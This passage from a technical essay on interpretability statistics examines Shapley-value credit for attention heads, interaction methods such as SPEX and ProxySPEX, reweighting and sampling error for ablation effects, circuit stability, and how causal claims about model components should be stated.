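We can apply this to the results of Gong and colleagues for GPT-2 small, treating the three name movers as one component and the eight backups as another. Ablating the name movers caused a loss of 0.28 logits, ablating the backups caused a loss of 0.30, and ablating both caused a loss of 1.30, so the interaction was 0.72. Each group gets half of the interaction, so the shares are 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups. The backups get a slightly larger share, although they matter mainly when the name movers are missing.

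### Shares across subgroups

Shapley values follow the averaging rule. Let v_g(S) be the mean score on subgroup g with the components in S intact. For every S, the population score is Σ p(g) × v_g(S), so the rise from restoring c is

v(S ∪ {c}) − v(S) = Σ p(g) × [v_g(S ∪ {c}) − v_g(S)].

The Shapley formula multiplies each rise by a weight that depends only on the size of S, which is the same in every subgroup. Adding over all S gives

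φ(c) = Σ p(g) × φ_g(c).

A head's share on the pooled prompts therefore equals the average of its shares on each template, weighted by how common the templates are. The shares of different heads also always add up to the joint effect. Ordinary ablation effects can be averaged over inputs in the same way, but the effects of separate components don't generally add up to the joint effect.

The usual conditions still apply: the score must be a mean, the replacement values must be the same in every subgroup, and the researcher must average the shares before converting them to percentages.

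### Equal shares for opposite arrangements

Two heads get 0.5 each whether either is enough for the right answer (OR) or the model needs both (AND).

| Arrangement | Score with neither | Score with one | Score with both | Share of each head | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |

In the OR case, a head adds 1 if it returns first and nothing if it returns second. In the AND case, it adds nothing if it returns first and 1 if it returns second. A head's average contribution is the same in both cases, but a researcher who wants a smaller model can remove one of the OR heads without losing performance, while removing one of the AND heads eliminates it.

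A pairwise interaction index distinguishes the two. It takes the quantity

v(S ∪ {c, d}) − v(S ∪ {c}) − v(S ∪ {d}) + v(S)

and averages it over sets S of the other components, with weights like those in the Shapley formula. With only two components, S is always empty and the index is simply −I(c, d), so negative values indicate redundancy. The index is linear too, which means that it averages to zero over an equal mixture of OR and AND inputs. It has to be calculated separately for each subgroup to reveal either arrangement.

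With more than two components, the index can detect redundancy that pairwise ablation misses. If any one of three heads is enough, every pairwise interaction in the intact model is zero. The index for each pair is still −½, because half of its weight falls on the case where the third head is ablated, and there the pair's interaction is −1.

This example also shows how poorly shares can predict the results of ablations. Each head has a share of ⅓, so adding the shares of the intact heads predicts a score of ⅓ when one head is intact and ⅔ when two are. The true score is 1 in both cases. Over all eight combinations of intact and ablated heads, the total squared error of these predictions is nearly twice that of always guessing the average score.

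Shares also depend on what counts as one component. Suppose either head c or head d is enough to produce the effect, and d works only if both of its halves do. If we treat each head as one component, c and d get ½ each. If we treat the halves of d as separate components, c gets ⅔ and each half gets ⅙, so the total for d falls from ½ to ⅓ even though the network is the same.

### Averaging over damaged models

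The Shapley value averages a component's effect over every possible number of other intact components, giving each number equal weight. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a head's ordinary ablation effect, measured with all the other heads intact, gets only 1/144 of the weight, or 0.7%. The rest goes to effects measured with at least one other head missing. On average, about half of the other heads are missing, although a language model never runs this way in ordinary use.

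In the measurements of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. If we divide the effect of all 144 heads, 3.68, between the circuit and the rest, the circuit gets 3.50 and the other heads get 0.18. The 0.18 is the average of 1.44 and −1.08, so it doesn't describe the other heads' effect in either condition.

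The main argument for using these damaged backgrounds is that redundancy can't be detected without them. A method that ablates single heads in the intact model would assign no credit to either OR head. A second argument is that components' contributions also vary in normal use. If head d contributes nothing on some prompts, head c's effect without d is relevant to those prompts.

The second defence is only partly convincing. Resample ablation gives each head an output that it produces on some input, but resampling 72 heads independently probably creates combinations that no input would produce. The problem is smaller when a researcher divides the effect of a few heads and leaves the rest of the model intact.

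She could also divide the total between one head and everything else. The head's Shapley value is then the average of its noising and denoising effects. For name mover 9.9 this is (0.294 + 2.575) / 2 = 1.43, and for S-inhibition head 8.6 it is 0.60. Name mover 9.6 gets 0.31, although the working model does better without it. These values don't add up across heads, because each calculation divides the total between a different pair.

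### Sampling and sparsity

An exact Shapley value requires the score of every subset, and 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Researchers instead draw random orders and average how much the score rises when each head is added. One order takes about 144 evaluations of the model and gives one measurement for each head. If a head's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across orders, reducing the standard error to 0.05 logits takes 100 orders, or 14,400 evaluations, each over the whole set of prompts.

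In 2004, Keinan and colleagues introduced this approach for networks as Multi-perturbation Shapley Analysis. It estimates contributions from experiments that disable several units at once. In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* applied the approach to image classifiers, using a sampling method that focuses on the most important units.

More recent methods estimate the interactions themselves and rely on sparsity, the assumption that only a few are large. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) studies interactions among parts of an input, such as the words in the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a single score treat "never" and "fails" as positive, although the praise comes from their combination.

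SPEX masks different sets of words and describes the model's output with Fourier coefficients, one for each possible set of words. With two words or components, the coefficient for the pair is

F(c, d) = ¼ × [v(∅) − v(c) − v(d) + v(c, d)],

which is −¼ for OR and +¼ for AND. The masking patterns sort the coefficients into groups, and each measurement gives the sum of a group. If a group contains only one large coefficient, shifting the masks in certain ways flips its sign in a pattern that identifies the words involved. Kang and colleagues read this pattern with an error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels.

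SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods, and it reconstructs a model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each input one score. For 100 inputs, it needs about 20,000 runs of the model. That is far fewer than the 75 million possible five-way interactions among 100 inputs, but it still takes a lot of compute for a large model.

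*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by also using the fact that large interactions are often nested. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, dropping one member from a large interaction left another large interaction more than 80% of the time. Decision trees are good at learning nested patterns, so Butler and colleagues run the model on random masks, fit boosted decision trees to the results and calculate the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set. The method works less well when the subsets of a large interaction don't also have large interactions.

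Their formulas also convert the coefficients into Shapley values:

φ(c) = −2 × Σ F(S) ÷ |S|, over sets S that include c and have an odd number of members.

This formula has no coefficients for pairs, so OR and AND give the same shares. Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, predicted the outputs for randomly masked inputs less accurately than a constant guess.

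### Interactions among 96 attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied the first three layers, three in the middle and the last three, treating each set as a separate group of 96 heads. For each group, they zero-ablated 5,000 random subsets of heads and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. Each subset took about 1.7 seconds on one H100 GPU, or roughly two and a half hours per group.

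The 96 heads have 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples, so without sparsity, 5,000 accuracies could barely determine the pairwise interactions and could not determine the three-way ones. If the number of runs had to grow with the number of heads as Butler and colleagues assume it grows with the number of inputs, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would need about 8,300 subsets. All 1,024 heads of the Llama model would need about 82,000, which would take 39 hours at the same speed.

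The researchers used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep and tested the smaller models on the other 111 questions. At every level of pruning they report, ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy than an additive model (lasso regression) fitted to the same data. It also did better than the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. This suggests that the interactions contain useful information that scores for individual heads do not. However, the test set is small, so the standard error is nearly 5 percentage points at an accuracy of 60%.

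Interactions, particularly between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers. The ablation method may have created some of these interactions. After zeroing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate, so removing half of a layer's heads doubled the output of the others. This makes heads in the same layer interact even if they otherwise work independently. But the researchers rescaled the early layers the same way, so rescaling alone probably doesn't explain the increase with depth.

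The score was also an average over 120 questions. Components may have been redundant for some questions and dependent on each other for others, and averaging could have cancelled these interactions before the trees could learn them. Fitting the method separately to groups of questions would show whether this happened, though each score would be noisier.

### Fair division as a different question

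For two components, the Shapley value can be written as

φ(c) = ½ × [v(c) + v(c, d)] − ½ × [v(∅) + v(d)].

For two components c and d, the Shapley value of c is the mean score with c intact minus the mean score with c ablated, counting the two states of d equally. It is also the main effect of c in an analysis of variance with equal numbers in all four combinations, so Lewontin's criticism applies to it directly. The Shapley value weights the backgrounds by convention, so the result doesn't depend on how common each background is. But the convention isn't based on the backgrounds in which the component actually works.

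Northcott's example of a farmer shows the practical difference. Her yield is 4 units per plant. A new greenhouse would raise it to 6, a new strain of plant would raise it to 8, and both together would lower it to 2. She can afford only one, so she should buy the new strain. Northcott points out that analysis of variance would favour the greenhouse, because it assigns some variation to the greenhouse and none to the strain. The Shapley values are 0 for the strain and −2 for the greenhouse. They rank the strain higher, but a value of 0 gives her no reason to buy it, even though the strain alone would double her yield.

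The same shares make more sense if she has already bought both and wants to divide the blame for losing 2 units. The strain would have added 4 and the greenhouse 2, but their interaction removed 8, and each is assigned half of that loss. Shapley designed his rule for this kind of problem. Team members may accept the rule because it treats equal contributors equally, which seems fair. Attention heads have no claims to settle, so using the rule in a network needs another justification, such as wanting a ranking that doesn't overlook redundant heads.

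The Shapley value therefore answers a different question from the one Lewontin and Sober asked. Efficiency requires the whole joint effect to be divided among the components. This assumes that each portion of the effect belongs to a single component, which Lewontin denies when causes interact. Shapley's theorem shows that anyone who accepts the four properties must accept these shares, but it gives no independent reason to think that the mortar mixer built half the wall.

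## Does an overall effect hold for other inputs and other kinds of ablation?

An overall effect carries over to a new mix of inputs only if the effect within each subgroup stays the same and the subgroup effects are reweighted to match the new mix. Another kind of ablation requires a new measurement, because each kind measures a different effect. Some evidence suggests that attention heads selected on one kind of input can still matter on a very different kind, though with smaller effects.

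### Reweighting

Let q(g) be the share of subgroup g in the new population. If the subgroup effects stay fixed,

new population effect = Σ q(g) × E(c | g).

The head with effects of +2.0, 0 and −1.0 then has these population effects:

| Population | Shares | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 20%, 50%, 30% | 0.4 + 0 − 0.3 | 0.1 |
| more prompts on which it helps | 60%, 20%, 20% | 1.2 + 0 − 0.2 | 1.0 |
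| more prompts on which it harms | 10%, 50%, 40% | 0.2 + 0 − 0.4 | −0.2 |

Only the mix of prompts differs between the three rows.

Medical statisticians call this problem the transportability of a treatment effect. Mean differences are easier to transport than ratios. To reweight a mean difference, a researcher only needs to know what share of the new inputs have each combination of the features that change the head's effect. For risk ratios and odds ratios, as Remiro-Azócar explains, she generally also needs to know how often those features occur together with features that only make the task harder.

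Reweighting fails if the new population includes a subgroup that the researcher never sampled. Suppose a quarter of the new prompts mention both names twice, like the altered prompts that caused GPT-2 small to make errors, and the rest have the original mix. The population effect is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × u, where u is the unknown effect on the new prompts. If u could be anywhere from −3 to +3, the population effect could range from about −0.7 to 0.8.

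Reweighting also fails if the mix of prompts changes within a subgroup. The middle subgroup's effect of 0 might be an average of +3 on half of its prompts and −3 on the other half. If the +3 prompts grew to two thirds of that subgroup, its effect would rise to 1.0 and the population effect would rise to 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.6. Reweighting would still give 0.1, because the three subgroups' shares would remain 20%, 50% and 30%.

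Finally, the intervention must stay the same. Mean and resample ablation usually take their replacement values from the population, so a researcher who reweights old effects should keep the old reference prompts and report that they did.

### Sampling error

Suppose the head's effect varies from prompt to prompt within each subgroup with a standard deviation of 2, and a researcher tests 100 prompts from each. Each subgroup effect then has a standard error of 2 / √100 = 0.2. The errors in different subgroups are independent, so the standard error of the weighted average is

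√[Σ p(g)² × σ(g)² / n(g)] = √[(0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3²) × 0.2²] ≈ 0.12,

where σ(g) is the standard deviation in subgroup g and n(g) is the number of prompts tested.

The population effect has the smallest standard error of the four estimates, but it is the only nonzero effect whose sign is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.34. The effect of +2.0 is ten standard errors from zero, and the effect of −1.0 is five. The researcher can therefore be confident that the head helps on some prompts and harms on others without knowing whether it helps on average. Halving the standard error of each estimate would take 400 prompts per subgroup.

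Reweighting changes the standard error as well as the estimate. Suppose she had instead drawn 300 prompts in proportion to the original shares, with only 60 from the subgroup on which the head helps. In the population where that subgroup makes up 60% of prompts, those 60 prompts would receive most of the weight, and the standard error would be 0.16, compared with 0.13 for 100 prompts from each subgroup.

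These figures assume that she knows the shares exactly. If she estimated them from 100 inputs, the error in the original population effect would rise from 0.12 to about 0.16. The figures also assume that the prompts are independent. If she used resample ablation with one replacement input for all 100 prompts, the results would share an error that testing more prompts wouldn't remove.

### Small subgroups and late choices

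Splitting the data further makes each estimate noisier. If the researcher divides 300 IOI prompts among 15 templates and two name orders, each of the 30 subgroups has ten prompts, and each estimated effect has a standard error of 0.63. Even if the head had no effect in any subgroup, the largest of the 30 estimates would average about +1.3 and the smallest about −1.3. There would be a 79% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

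Choosing a subgroup after seeing the results is therefore risky, even if she can then explain why that template should be special. She can correct for the 30 comparisons by requiring stronger evidence from each. An estimate would then have to be about 2.0 from zero instead of 1.2, and a true effect of +2.0 would be detected only about half the time. It is better to find interesting subgroups with the first set of prompts and measure their effects on a fresh set. If she fixes the definition of the subgroup before using the fresh set, picking an extreme result from the first set doesn't bias the second estimate.

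A few broad subgroups, chosen in advance for a reason, are usually more informative than many narrow ones. But combining subgroups doesn't remove the differences within them, so the estimate can become more precise but less useful for predicting the effect in a new population.

### Unstable circuits

Circuit discovery adds another source of error because it turns estimated effects into a list of components or connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats the effect on one pair of prompts as a random variable and its mean over all such pairs as the quantity to estimate. A rule, such as a threshold, then selects the circuit from the estimates.

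They tested the stability of circuits for IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They used the bootstrap, running the whole search again on each of 100 datasets made by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed. They also reworded prompts, replaced means with medians, and changed the type of patching and the way they estimated effects.

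Exact effects in GPT-2 small varied widely between IOI inputs, and gradient-based estimates added noise. The extracted circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of the changes tested. When Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once on Greater-Than, they got many different circuits, and no method consistently produced similar ones.

A component's effect can vary widely and still have a precisely known mean, so their conclusion that the average is unreliable because the effect is volatile needs some qualification. The effect of name mover 9.9, for example, varied widely between prompt pairs, but with 1,000 pairs the standard error was only about 0.02, a small fraction of the mean.

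Thresholds are more fragile. A rule that keeps every head with an estimated effect above 0.1 would keep the head in the running example in about half of all samples. Suppose 20 heads are well above the threshold and another 20 are exactly on it. Two circuits from separate samples would then typically share 25 of the 35 heads that appear in either, an overlap of only 0.71, even though every estimate is unbiased.

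*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* gives a condition for finding the right shortlist of heads despite such errors. For 144 heads whose effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, it guarantees the correct top 26 from 1,000 prompts with 95% probability if the effects of the 26th and 27th heads differ by more than about 0.16. The bound is conservative, so a smaller gap might be enough in practice, but heads with nearly equal effects will often switch order in the ranking.

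Méloux and colleagues recommend routine bootstrapping and measures of stability. This is good advice for sampling error, but a bootstrap only reuses prompts already in the dataset, so it can't show what would happen on a new kind of prompt.

### What each ablation asks

Zero ablation measures what the head's whole output contributes, mean ablation measures what its variation around the average contributes, and resample ablation measures what happens when the head carries information from a different input.

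The answers can differ even in a very simple network. Suppose the head in the running example just adds 2.0, 0 or −1.0 to the score, depending on the subgroup, and nothing else in the network responds to it.

| Replacement | Effect on 20% | Effect on 50% | Effect on 30% | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 2.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| population mean (0.1) | 1.9 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| a random input from the population, on average | 1.9 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
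| mean of the first subgroup (2.0) | 0 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −1.9 |

The population effect in the second row must be zero, because replacing each value with the average of all the values doesn't change the average. It would be zero for any head that only adds to the score in this way, however important the head was. Mean ablation can have a large average effect on the IOI task partly because the useful output depends on the names. Writing "Mary" helps on one prompt and "Sara" on another, and the average of the two outputs helps little on either.

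Mean and resample ablation agree on average here, but they differ on single prompts. In the first subgroup, resampling causes a loss of 0, 2 or 3, depending on the replacement. When the score is a nonlinear function of the ablated activation, the averages generally differ too, because the score at the average activation is not the average of the scores. The choice of reference prompts can matter as much as the choice of method. The last row of the table also uses mean ablation, but with different reference prompts, and in an earlier example, using each subgroup's own mean made all of the effects disappear.

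In the Colosseum example, the contrasting prompt determined which components patching could reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes to the prompt to explore what a component tracks. They recommend using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle to confirm a whole circuit.

They generally prefer patching between prompts to zero or mean ablation because it is more precise and tends to keep activations closer to normal. That is a good reason to use patching to study what information a head carries. But zero ablation more directly tests what would happen if an engineer deleted the head.

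### Sensitivity of faithfulness scores

Circuit evaluations involve many other choices. In 2024, Miller and colleagues identified six:

- the size of the parts, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to damage a normal run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

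In a comparison of several well-known studies, no two had made the same six choices, so a circuit's score in one study is hard to compare with another circuit's score in a different study.

The score can depend even on how many prompts are averaged to compute the mean. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose as they averaged activations over more reference prompts, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the published figure of 87%. They hypothesize that a noisy mean pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a more precise one only removes information. This is plausible because a mean over one prompt is the same as a resampled value, and a mean over four independent prompts still has half the standard deviation of a single activation.

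In an online discussion of Miller and colleagues' work, a reader pointed out that "mean ablation" is underspecified unless the researcher names the dataset. A mean over IOI prompts, unlike one over ordinary web text, keeps whatever those prompts have in common. Researchers also need to report the number of reference prompts for the same reason.

These results concern circuits that researchers had found by 2023, but later tests of the IOI circuit are no more reassuring. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, its faithfulness was much lower under resample ablation than under mean ablation. Both scores are correct, but their average would not be the circuit's real faithfulness.

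### From symbols to sentences

Selecting heads on one kind of input and ablating them on another is a harder test than changing the proportions of familiar subgroups. The circuits for rare and common words passed such a test, but every prompt in it followed the same copying rule. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes a bigger change, from strings of letters to English sentences.

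The symbolic prompts contained 200 letters, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. The researchers compared prompts containing 50 Bs with prompts containing 150, and measured how the change affected a language model's preference between two answer words, neither of which was correct. They then searched for small sets of heads where zero-ablating the heads removed most of the shift in preference and patching in their mean outputs from the opposite count reproduced it.

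In the natural-language task, the model read 16 reports about something that could be in one of two states, such as open or closed, and had to say whether more reports supported one state than the other. The words for the two states appeared equally often, because some reports used negation ("the item is not closed"), so the model could not find the answer by counting words. Pythia-410M, a model with 384 heads, was right 77.2% of the time. Always giving the same answer would have been right 50% of the time.

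| Eight heads ablated | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| selected on natural-language prompts | 15.2 |
| selected only on symbolic prompts | 8.2 |
| chosen at random from the same layers | 0.8 |

The search on symbolic prompts therefore found heads that matter for the sentences, and because the layers were matched, the heads' depth does not explain the effect. But ablating these heads removed only about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, compared with 56% for heads selected on the sentences themselves.

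In an expanded version of the test, accuracy fell by 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2. These figures have no confidence intervals, and each comes from a single run of the selection procedure. What the heads do is also unclear, because both tasks required a "yes" or "no" answer. The heads might help the model weigh evidence or merely write one of those words.

The answer words seem to matter. The researchers selected heads using "various" and "successful" as the answers, then tested them with "cat" and "dog". Ablating these heads removed 38% of the shift in preference, compared with 64% for newly selected heads. Across 1,024 combinations of letter order and answer words, a fixed set of heads met strict thresholds for both removing and reproducing the shift only 6% of the time.

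Effects sometimes transferred less well to a different letter order than to sentences. On a scale where 1 means patching reproduces the shift exactly and 0 means it does no better than not patching, the heads from the symbolic search scored about 0.45 on sentences. Sets of eight heads moved between letter orders scored from −0.84 to 0.89. How similar two kinds of prompt look is evidently a poor guide to whether an effect will transfer between them.

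The effects varied less across replacement values than across orders of the letters. For each order, the smallest share of the shift removed by any of eight replacement methods was between 52% and 81%. However, ablating the heads at the positions of the letters instead of at the end of the prompt removed 6% of the shift or less. The claim that these heads matter is therefore accurate only for the end of the prompt.

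The test also shows why the number of runs can be misleading. For three of the four letter orders, each count gave only one possible prompt, so running it 96 times provided no information about other prompts. Only the random order allowed a proper test of sampling error. For that order, the researchers repeated the whole selection procedure 99 times with relabelled data, and the original result was still statistically significant (p = 0.01).

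### What a causal claim should state

Two recent papers argue that interpretability researchers should say more precisely what their experiments show. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to state their estimand, intervention class and equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity they want to know. The intervention class is the set of changes the claim covers, such as zeroing one head. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

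Joshi and colleagues also distinguish three levels of causal claim: that two things go together, that changing one changes the other on average, and that the output on a particular input would have been different after a change. Ablations support claims at the second level for the tested prompts. They don't show that a circuit is the only mechanism for a behaviour or that it will work on new prompts. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. This is a rough estimate, because language models did much of the rating and estimates from seven of them ranged from 34% to 66%.

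The third level is less of a problem for a single ablation, because a researcher can directly measure the effect of a given replacement on one prompt. But she can't tell from this measurement whether the head is necessary more broadly, since a different replacement or the loss of a backup could change the result.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that authors should explain why their evidence supports a causal conclusion at all, and that a high faithfulness score doesn't explain this. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the score captures the behaviour in question. Backup heads could clearly violate the second assumption.

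Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a section devoted to these assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not have known what sections the papers contained. A smaller audit searched the main texts of ten papers and also found no such section, although six of the papers discussed their assumptions in part. The ten papers were not a random sample, and only one person coded them.

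The demands look like this for the running head, assuming that zero ablation produced the three effects:

| What to state | Who asks for it | Answer for the running head |
|---|---|---|
| the quantity measured | Joshi and colleagues | mean loss of logit difference under zero ablation: 0.1 |
| alternatives not ruled out | Joshi and colleagues | other heads may compensate for part of the loss |
| what the researcher varied | Joshi and colleagues | the replacement value |
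| where the claim applies | Joshi and colleagues | prompts with shares of 20%, 50% and 30% |
| whether the claim is causal, and the strategy behind it | Lin and Liu | causal: the same prompts, with and without the head |
| numbered assumptions, with reasons | Lin and Liu | the shares are right, and the tested prompts represent their subgroups |
| a test of each assumption, or what would count against it | Lin and Liu | new prompts from a subgroup give a different effect |
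| what follows if an assumption fails | Lin and Liu | with shares of 10%, 50% and 40%, the effect is −0.2 |

Saying only that the head has an effect of 0.1 would meet neither set of requirements, since it leaves out the ablation and the population. If a researcher reports only the population effect, readers can't tell this head from one with an effect of 0.1 on every prompt. The subgroup effects distinguish the two heads, but they don't show whether the head acts directly or through later heads.

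Lin and Liu's assumptions for patching are stronger than the modest claim in the table requires. Dormant pathways may respond to the ablation, but their response is part of what the model does when it loses the head, so the loss of 0.1 is still correct. The assumptions matter if the researcher also claims that the head performs a particular job by itself. Authors who make stronger claims should therefore disclose more.

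Neither list explicitly includes a standard error. This omission is serious for this head because the estimate is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.12, so it is unclear whether the head helps on average even in the population where the researcher measured it.
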